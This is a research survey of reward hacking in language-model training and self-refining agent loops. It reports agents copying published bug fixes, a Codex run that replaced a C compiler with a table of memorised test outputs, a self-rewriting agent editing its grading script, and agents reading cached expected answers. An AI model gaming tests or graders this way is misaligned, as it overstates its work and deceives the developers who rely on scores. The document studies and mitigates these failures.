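| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Meanwhile the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7.

The model clearly stopped giving answers, but we can't infer much from the figures about its legal skill afterwards. It had little skill to lose, since a coin toss would get half of these questions right. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose in the larger set and fell in the smaller one, but both results depend on a few dozen answers at most.

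A length limit probably explains much of this. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, leaving no room for an answer that had to come last. Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer, and suggest retesting the trained model with a higher limit.

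On either explanation, the reward gave the model no incentive to answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a reward for correctness would have to be worth more than about 2 points for a short correct answer to score as well as those responses. Asking for the answer first or capping the reward for length would be easier.

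A separate score was meant to detect responses that look more expert than they are. It used the same surface features as the reward and depended mostly on length, so training raised it from 0.84 to 0.98, almost its maximum. At that point it could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

### Do programmatic verifiers solve the problem?

For code and much of mathematics, developers can use a program to check the answer itself. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume it to be robust against reward hacking. This assumption is partly right, because length, flattery and a confident tone do not affect whether code passes a unit test. But the test checks only the behaviour that somebody encoded in it, not how the agent arrived at its program.

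*MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's agents went looking for the published solutions to their repository-repair tasks. In these tasks, which resemble those in SWE-bench, the agent works on an old version of a project and has to fix a bug that the project's developers fixed long ago. The solution is therefore public, as it is for many public benchmarks built from old repositories.

On a task about a Windows bug in pytest, a testing tool for Python, the agent installed a newer release of pytest and read the corrected source code. On a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, it downloaded the latest version of the project and opened the relevant file. On another, from the web framework Django, it read the history of the original bug report. Each of these actions can lead to a patch that passes every test.

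Xiaomi wanted the model to get better at repairing code, but these attempts earned full reward for finding a repair that already existed, so the reward reinforced the search for existing fixes. Such a search isn't misconduct in general, and would be sensible for a programmer at work.

Xiaomi's countermeasures began before reinforcement learning. Its researchers collected cases of hacking from early experiments and turned them into training examples in which the model recognises the faulty reasoning, revises it and continues with the task. They also removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files from the environments, along with any later changes in the project's history. They blocked access to outside copies of the fix and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

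The researchers then had a separate "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for remaining leaks. They gave it examples from early experiments, in which agents had recovered solutions from cached files or preinstalled copies of the project. It checked these known routes and also found many that the researchers had not seen in training. They closed the leaks and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could find no successful exploit in any environment.

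During training, a grading agent looked for signs that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer. When it confirmed a case, it set that attempt's reward to zero and recalculated the advantages for the whole group. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, this leaves three passes and an average reward of 0.19. The genuine repairs now have an advantage of +0.81 and the copied one has −0.19, so training discourages copying.

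Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. That is a good result, but 2% of the 25,000 attempts in each step would still be 500 hacks, and the figure leaves out any that the grader missed. Because Xiaomi applied all these measures together, it is hard to know which mattered most.

Blocking every leak would still leave the tests incomplete. Xiaomi compared training with and without an additional agent that judged the quality of passing patches. Without the judge, models increasingly wrote code that suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Such changes make a test more likely to pass but make the software harder to maintain. With the judge, patches tended to be smaller and to stay within the scope of the request.

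Xiaomi partly addressed the limits of programmatic verifiers by bringing back a judge model with restricted powers. On most coding tasks, the judge could only shift credit among attempts that had passed the tests. This keeps the judge's preferences from replacing the tests, but the model being trained can still learn to produce passing solutions that match those preferences.

A more careful verifier can also help. In Xiaomi's security tasks, an agent must find an input that triggers a particular bug. An existing check accepts an input if it crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. That check rejects correct inputs if the official repair was incomplete. Xiaomi instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report. This check is quick and gives the same result every time, but it would presumably also accept an input that triggered a different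 bug, if the crash was of the same type and in the same place.

### Does training teach models to serve the grader?

Copying a published fix works for only one kind of task, but a model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish it from a model that is not seeking reward.

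To test whether a model is reward-seeking, researchers train two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then get the same programming tasks. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies write code that follows the grader's supposed preference.

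The documents must give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because when the documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everybody else shared it. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

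They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one favouring honesty and the other completion of the task. The model broke its promise this often:

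| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. In a broader set of 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to other parties tended to grow over the run, while conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, showed little change. This makes it less likely that the model had simply become better at acting on anything it read in the documents.

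The strength of the trend varied between tests. In the promise test, both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate well below its original level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. These versions also had no safety training, so the figures don't show how a released model behaves.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find it. This suggests that training on verifiable rewards need not produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result, which came from a different model and training run.

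One possible reason for such differences is the variety of the training tasks. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Any one shortcut earns reward on 1% of them, while the habit of working out what the grader checks could earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model, in which enough task diversity makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant after training, even when it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the initial rate multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

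If real training works this way, developers face a trade-off, because they also rely on variety to produce skills that transfer. Xiaomi varied its tasks and harnesses for this reason. Højmark and colleagues add that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts its graders gets high reward in the new environments too.

A toy model can't settle how strong this effect is in practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The repair example shows a simple case of such a pressure. Copying spreads while copied patches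 have an advantage of +0.75, and declines once the grader reduces that advantage to −0.19. Knowing which pressure is responsible would help a developer decide whether to change the grader, the tasks or something else.

Hacking learned in training can also affect behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, against 33 for the original model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that, without being told to, models often learned to exploit loopholes built into four games, including one for tampering with the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that such habits can grow into deception that survives later safety training. Good traits can transfer too. OpenAI mixed a small amount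 of training on traits such as concern for human welfare into a broader programme, and the resulting model did better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests for reward hacking and deception.

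## What happens when an agent rewrites its own prompts or code for a score?

A refinement loop can game a score without changing any weights, because each round builds on whichever prompt or program scored highest. A rewritten prompt is easier to inspect than a trained model, but Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that its effect can still be hard to predict. One added line may change an agent's behaviour far more than a long addition does. A bad line in a shared prompt also affects every later task that uses the prompt.

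### SpecBench: visible tests and hidden tests

The problem is easy to measure in code because researchers can hold back some of the tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. In the researchers' reference versions, these ranged from a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, with about 110,000.

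For each task the agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, which each checked one feature. It could run these, revise its code and run them again. Afterwards an average of 93 hidden tests checked combinations of features. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test could ask for all three in one query. The specification already required these combinations, and the reference program for each task passes both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

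gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Researchers at Weco AI made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search strategy used with it.

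Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The apparent effect of length may also be due to thinner testing. The short tasks had 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code on average, and the long ones had 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one-ninth as many tests per line. A team that wrote more tests for its larger programs might well see a weaker trend.

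In one run on the C compiler task, Codex scored well on the visible tests without writing a real compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. It compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that recognises each test program and produces the recorded output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

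The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search strategy ranked versions by visible score, so it selected the table over the compiler.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. It stayed above zero throughout, and with Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps.

### Gains on the proxy alone

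An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, looked at loops in which an agent improves existing code over 100 steps. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent worked on kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. It saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. The study also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, where the agent saw its score on a few test cases and the hidden score covered the full set.

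The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were hacks. On KernelBench the rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

This definition is broad. Suppose a kernel takes up 1% of the time needed to train a model. Doubling its speed would make training only about 0.5% faster, which measurement noise could easily hide, and the result would then count as a hack even though the kernel is faster. Other kernels become fast by dropping something that training needs, such as the calculation of gradients, and these are much closer to what "hack" usually means. Part of the rise over time also doesn't reflect cheating, because only a run with a visible gain can count as a hack, and more runs have one after 100 steps than after 10.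 The figures are a good guide to how often a visible gain brought no benefit in real use, but they don't measure how often the agents cheated.

The researchers also tried self-critique, in which the model looks back over the run and considers whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. The share of hacks depended on when it did this:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
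|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of this is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing each new best score reduced hacking by 19 points on one benchmark and increased it by 21 on the other. The critique changed only the instructions for later attempts, and the loop kept selecting by the same score.

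### Is the gap gaming or unfinished work?

A sceptic could say that SpecBench mostly measures incomplete programs. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which is easier to explain by a lack of skill than by clever exploitation. Zhao and colleagues' own inspection of the programs partly supports this view. They found that deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare, and that much more often the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

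Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores in SpecBench must come from the connections between features, which the visible tests did not cover. Harder hidden tests can produce a gap without any gaming, but that gap is small when visible scores are close to 100%, as they were in SpecBench. Suppose each visible test needs one feature, each hidden test needs three, and each feature works or fails independently of the others. If each feature works 80% of the time, the program passes 80% of the visible tests and 0.8³, or 51%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 29 points. At 98% per feature, it passes 94% of the hidden tests, and the gap is only 4 points.

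One experiment helps show whether the agents could have built those connections. The researchers added tests of feature combinations to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent was able to do the work but had no incentive to do it before. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. In those cases, the agents more likely lacked the ability.

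A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear when nobody is optimising for the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of its failures involved invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The tests used in its development checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

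The sceptic is largely right about intent. The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, and missing skill, missing tests and outright exploits all contribute to it. The overstatement matters to a developer deciding whether to ship the program, whatever its cause, but the right fix depends on the cause. A stronger model may help with missing skill, but only a different score or selection rule would have stopped the search from choosing the fake compiler. The cause is clear in that run, because the hidden score fell from 43% to zero while the visible score rose.

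A small gap isn't proof of quality either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

### Three failures in commercial use

Rewriting prompts can lead to the same problem, especially when a judge model does the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running commercial prompt-refinement loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. It is a field report without controlled experiments, and most of its test suites had fewer than 20 cases, but it is useful for showing how particular failures happened.

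In the compliance suites, an agent had to find faults in contract clauses and explain them. A judge model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. It had even failed correct explanations that lacked the expected phrase. The refiner changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faults did not change.

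The size of that jump is uncertain because the two percentages probably come from different numbers of cases. No single set of fewer than 65 cases can give both, and the compliance suites had at most 19 cases each. Even so, such a rise would look like real progress to anyone who saw only the score.

In one case, a loop was refining the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The refiner replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced free-form text with no ratings, and the program reading its output silently filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt as its best.

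For example, if experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and an over-generous judge rates them 4, 5 and 4, the judge's average error is 1.33. Rating all three programs 3 lowers the average error to 0.67, even though identical ratings can't show which program is better. A measure such as the correlation between the two sets of ratings would have revealed the problem, because a constant has no correlation with anything. In Wahi's case, a person noticed it during an audit.

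An import program had turned reviewers' comments into an answer key. It marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The key therefore listed as compliant an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the key and marked the report as an error. To fix this supposed error, the refiner deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

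In the wrong-label case, unlike the other two, the loop worked as it should and exploited no weakness, but the agent became worse at its job because the answer key was wrong. The same import error in a one-off evaluation would have produced one wrong result, whereas here it removed a skill the agent needed for every later contract.

Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a system in which fixed mechanical checks can overrule the judge. A loop with write access to its own grader can game its score even if the judge has no weakness. In a deliberate test in *Harmony Harness* (2026), a self-rewriting agent without file protections went straight to editing the grading script, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

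### Gains that carry over to new tasks

Some loops end differently. On Wahi's largest suite, refinement raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real improvement, although the held-out gain is only two cases.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues offer much stronger evidence in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026). Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores up to 1, depending mostly on whether each cited page exists, is relevant and supports the claim. They used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks to refine the agent's two prompts with GEPA, the prompt-rewriting loop that Agrawal and colleagues compared with reinforcement learning. They then tested the refined prompts on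 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither set.

The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.051 to 0.107. Scores improved on 287 tasks and fell on 147. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112. The refiner found some sensible rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it.

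The validation score overstated the improvement, however. In the main run it rose by 0.202, about 2.6 times the gain on new topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but the copied answers seem to have added nothing to the score. When Lumer and colleagues ran the prompt on the 24 training questions, the score rose by only 0.090, hardly more than on new topics, and the agent's rate of correct answers stayed at 92%. This is probably because the agent could already find most answers and lost its points on citations.

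The likelier explanation is luck, as in the noisy example with 100 prompts. The loop chose the best of seven candidates using an inconsistent judge's scores on 24 tasks, which favours a lucky candidate. The difference between validation and test gains also varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs, as one would expect from luck.

The kind of feedback also mattered. The refiner normally read separate comments on each aspect of the citations, and the average change on new topics was +0.075. When it got only a single number, the average change was −0.021. Each average comes from two runs, so the exact values mean little, but the direction makes sense because a refiner with only a total has to guess what went wrong.

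The main result has two limits. First, a version of the prompt without the copied answers recovered about 57% of the gain on 100 tasks. This suggests a person could have written most of the useful rules without any search, though 100 tasks are too few to settle it. Second, and more importantly, testing on new topics rules out memorised answers, but the prompt may still be tuned to what the judge models score highly, since the same models scored the training and test tasks. To check this, the researchers rescored 12 tasks with a model from another company and found a larger gain (0.129 against 0.069), which is reassuring, though 12 tasks is a very small sample.

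Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, tested transfer more directly. A Reflexion agent retries the same task, so it can profit from a note that the lamp is on desk 1. In their setup, the agent gets one attempt at each task and then moves on to new ones. A second model, the reflector, reads the record of three attempts and rewrites the agent's prompt for the next batch. The researchers trained reflectors with reinforcement learning on some types of task and tested them on others. The agent's own weights never changed. The table shows its success rates, averaged over ten runs:

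| New type of task | Original prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away (ALFWorld) | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Find and place two objects (ALFWorld) | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Cross a dark room (MiniHack) | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% |
| Read an item (MiniHack) | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
| Put on an item (MiniHack) | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Zap an item (MiniHack) | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

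With five attempts per batch instead of three, the trained reflector beat the untrained one on all six.

The improvement over the original prompt looks larger than it is because the researchers picked the best of ten prompts from each run, using the same fixed tasks that supplied the reported score. The original prompt had no such advantage. Comparing the two reflectors is fairer because both benefited from the selection, and their scores mostly differ by 3 to 8 points. Transfer to a different benchmark was uneven. Of the reflectors trained on the grid game MiniHack, the one that read five attempts beat the untrained model on four of the six ALFWorld task types, while the one that read three did worse than the untrained model on all six. The experiments used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

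Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, asked which part of a prompt produces such gains. On ALFWorld, rules for self-correction, such as not repeating an action that had no effect, raised success on 134 held-out tasks by about 12 points. Refining the agent's role, strategy or output format made no significant difference. On WebShop, a simulated online store, none of these changes helped.

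The company that built SpecBench has also shown that an agent can rewrite its own code and game its scores less. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a loop proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. The agent worked towards visible scores, but the loop accepted only the seven rewrites that raised the average of a set of scores hidden from the agent. On four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of kernel tasks, its rate of reward hacking was 32%, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the engineers' version. The fake compiler won its run because that search selected on visible tests. This loop would have rejected a table of memorised answers, because the table would have failed the hidden tests.

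### When the gains do not carry over

Smaller studies have found mixed results. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Twelve improved on validation, and nine of those also improved on the test. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a gain of 15.6 points during selection became a loss of 3.2 on held-out HotpotQA questions, but both prompts that GEPA had refined for mathematics did better on new problems.

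GEPA fared worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at the command line. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used three methods to refine the same agent on 12 hard tasks, then tested each result on those 12 plus 10 new ones. GEPA rewrote only the prompt. Meta Harness edited the code around the model. RELAI-VCL could change either, and it rejected any edit that broke a task the agent could already do. Each agent tried every task twice, and the number of successes on the new tasks follows from the published percentages:

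| Agent | 12 original tasks | All 22 tasks | Successes on the 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 62.5% | 56.8% | 10 of 20 |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 14 of 20 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 13 of 20 |

GEPA's gain on the original tasks did not carry over, and on all 22 tasks its agent ended up slightly below where it had started. The drop was one success in 44 attempts, which is too small to show that GEPA made the agent worse. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It had grown from 5 lines to 103, including lessons for three tasks by name. One lesson gave the exact file path that a test expected, which can't help with any other task.

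The contrast with the deep-research agent probably has more to do with the tasks than with GEPA. Every deep-research task required the same skill, so a rule about citations learned on one topic applied to the next. The Terminal-Bench tasks ranged from configuring a web server to breaking a cipher, and the refiner had few common faults to find across 12 of them.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi credit RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against breaking tasks that already work. They work for RELAI, the company behind the method, and the sample is small, so their explanation needs independent confirmation. One instruction that the method added to the agent also suggests a different explanation. It tells the agent to look for nearby tests and verifier scripts, so that it knows what will be checked, and to try out the finished product before stopping. Trying out the product is good engineering, but looking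 for the tests could raise the score on any automatically graded task, including new ones, without making the agent better at the work.

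## What is the case for withholding the answer key from refinement?

The winning deep-research prompt contained a list of training questions with their answers, and GEPA's prompt for Terminal-Bench contained a file path that one of the tests expected. Gold-free refinement tries to prevent such leaks by withholding the answer key from the refiner.

### What counts as gold-free

A refinement loop is gold-free if the parts that attempt tasks or propose changes never read the reference answers, labels or hidden tests. An evaluator outside the loop may still grade with them. In the earlier notation, where each task is a pair (x, m), the refiner may see the question x, the agent's output y, the record of the attempt and perhaps the score μ(y, m), but never m itself.

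Gold-free refinement keeps the answer key but restricts access to it. This differs from evaluation with no key at all, as when a judge model rates essays for which nobody has written a reference. That kind of evaluation has no key to leak, but its score is only as good as the judge.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, set a stricter condition, which they call "reference-free", for a loop they built at Google Cloud. The agent, its reviewer and the component that writes new rules never access reference answers, test cases, hidden verifiers or official rubrics. They also get no scores from the official evaluator, which grades only the finished harness. The loop instead uses the training tasks' descriptions, the tools' documentation, the agent's attempts and a language model's verdicts on those attempts. The language model turns each task description into a checklist before the agent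 starts and later checks the attempt against it.

Between the full key and GUARD's rule there are several levels of access:

| What the refiner gets | In the contract example | Gold-free? |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | "Question 17: the notice period is 90 days" | No |
| A verdict on each question | "Question 17: wrong" | Yes |
| A total score | "68 out of 100" | Yes |
| Acceptance or rejection of each change | "Rewrite discarded" | Yes |
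| Nothing from the key | No feedback based on the lawyers' answers | Yes |

A right-or-wrong verdict can be almost as informative as the answer. On a yes-or-no question, "wrong" reveals the answer, and even total scores can leak answers over many rounds.

Real loops often combine levels. In Wahi's PROCTOR, the refiner works from failed training cases, but the system extracts only the total pass rate from the held-out cases. The SpecBench team's self-rewriting research agent worked towards visible scores, while the loop used hidden scores only to decide which rewrites to accept.

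A refiner can receive explanations of its errors without seeing the answer key. A comment such as "the page you cited does not support this claim" identifies the error without giving an answer. When Lumer and colleagues replaced such comments with a single number, the gain on new topics disappeared. When they kept the comments but reduced the scores to three levels, the gain was 0.079, about the same as the 0.075 with fine-grained scores. These results are only a rough guide because each setting had two runs, but they suggest that the comments helped the refiner more than precise scores did.

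### Ariadne: a reflection step without the answers

Ariadne's *0030, Reflexion over the eval harness* (2026) illustrates the term well. Ariadne is a small software project whose agents search for evidence and write notes with citations. The document records a design decision, accepted on 7 June 2026, about a command that examines a disappointing run and proposes an improvement.

The command runs only if it has a score from the external evaluator. It reads the scores, the log of the agent's steps, the finished note and the citations, but it never loads the reference answers. Some of its findings are based only on the agent's behaviour, such as an uncited claim or a repeated search. Others start from a low score. If the agent missed relevant evidence, the command can use the agent's steps to propose a different way of searching, but it can't identify the missing evidence. It can't edit the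 scoring code either. It writes its proposals to a file, and a person decides whether to adopt them.

The maintainers considered letting the command read the reference answers so it could explain failures. They rejected this because the agent would learn the held-out answers, "scoring better without getting better". They also rejected a loop that applies its own changes automatically, and self-criticism with no external score, because a model that made an error is likely to miss it again on review.

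This is one small project's untested design. The maintainers put off building the step that would rescore the agent after a change, so the record contains no evidence that the proposals help. The record also describes the leakage route as structurally closed, which seems slightly too strong. The answers could still reach the command if the score file included them, or if the agent came across them during its run and they ended up in the log.

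### The argument, premise by premise

The case for withholding the key rests on four premises:

1. The score is supposed to be evidence about tasks that nobody has answered yet.
2. A refiner that reads the key can raise the score by copying answers into the agent's prompt, notes or code.
3. Copied answers do not help with new tasks.
4. The score does not show whether it rose because of copying or because of better work.

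If these claims are true and the refiner has read the answer key, a higher score is weak evidence that the agent will do better on new tasks.

The contract example shows how weak. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 60%, and a rewrite scores at least 70 on the 100 questions. The company wants to know how strongly this favours a real improvement, say to a true rate of 70%, over no improvement. The answer is a ratio:

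strength of evidence = P(score ≥ 70 if better) / P(score ≥ 70 if no better)

An agent with a true rate of 70% has a 55% chance of scoring 70 or more. An agent still at 60% has a 2.5% chance. Without copying, such a score is therefore about 22 times as likely after a real improvement as after a useless rewrite. Suppose the refiner has the key, and one in ten of its useless rewrites copies enough answers to be sure of reaching 70. The chance for a useless rewrite rises from 2.5% to about 12%, and the ratio falls from 22 to 4.5. If half of the useless rewrites copy this much, the ratio is about 1.1, and the company learns almost nothing from the score.

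The calculation covers a single rewrite. Choosing the best of many weakens the evidence further, with or without a key.

Each premise has exceptions. The first fails if the company only wants answers to the same 100 questions, because a list of copied answers would then be a good product. The third is weaker in narrow fields where the same facts keep coming up. Lumer and colleagues point out that a stored answer about a company or a policy can keep scoring well until the fact changes.

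The second premise is only that copying can raise the score, and in the deep-research experiment it apparently did not. Lumer and colleagues found copied answers in the first change the loop accepted, some of which did not match the dataset's reference answers. On new questions about the training topics, the score rose by 0.071 where the prompt contained copied answers and by 0.154 where it didn't. Copying helps only when the agent would otherwise get the answer wrong, which this agent seldom did.

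As for the fourth premise, a developer could read the prompt as well as the score. This catches crude copying, such as a list of questions with their answers, but Wahi explains that it does not always work. Suppose the refiner adds a rule that contracts may not run for more than 24 months. The limit may come from a published standard, or the refiner may have picked it because three failed cases happened to exceed it. The wording can be identical, but only the rule from the standard has a justification outside the test set. Wahi concludes that the difference lies in "provenance, not phrasing". A refiner without access to the key at least can't have taken the rule directly from it.

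### Correct labels that decide when to stop

A score can depend on the answer key even if the refiner never reads it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined earlier reports, including the one on Reflexion, that language models could correct their own reasoning. In its experiments, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

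They ran this in two ways. In one, as in the earlier studies, the researchers checked each answer against the correct label and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and dataset | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
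| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them, because with labels the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one and gets extra tries at the questions it got wrong.

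Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so we can calculate how much this helps. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had then guessed at random among the four remaining options, without repeating itself, two more tries would have found the right answer half the time. Its score would have risen to 75.8 + 12.1 = 87.9%, so guessing alone could explain most of the rise to 89.7%. The same guessing would have raised GPT-4's score to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers.

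This loop is gold-free by the definition above, because the model learned at most that an answer was wrong. But the gain doesn't carry over to new questions, which have no labels to determine when to stop. So withholding the answers isn't enough, and the final score must also come from a run in which the agent gets only the feedback it will have in real use. For example, a coding agent may reasonably run a project's own tests while it works, because those tests will also be available when programmers use it.

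These results are for models from 2023, so they don't establish how well newer agents improve without outside feedback. But some later models also have trouble judging their own answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models and found that they were on average 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own output than from the same error in a user's message.

### Agents that copied cached answers

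Wahi's commercial system provides a more literal case of copying. In early runs, the agents had tools for reading files, and their working folders still contained the results of previous evaluations. One agent found its task ambiguous and looked around the folder. It opened a results file, read what the evaluator expected for the current case, and gave that text as its answer.

On the contract-analysis suite, agents that did this scored 47 out of 47. After Wahi had removed the cached files and the file tools, the same skill scored 68.1%, or 32 out of 47. Five other suites showed the same pattern:

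| Suite | Cases | With cached answers | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

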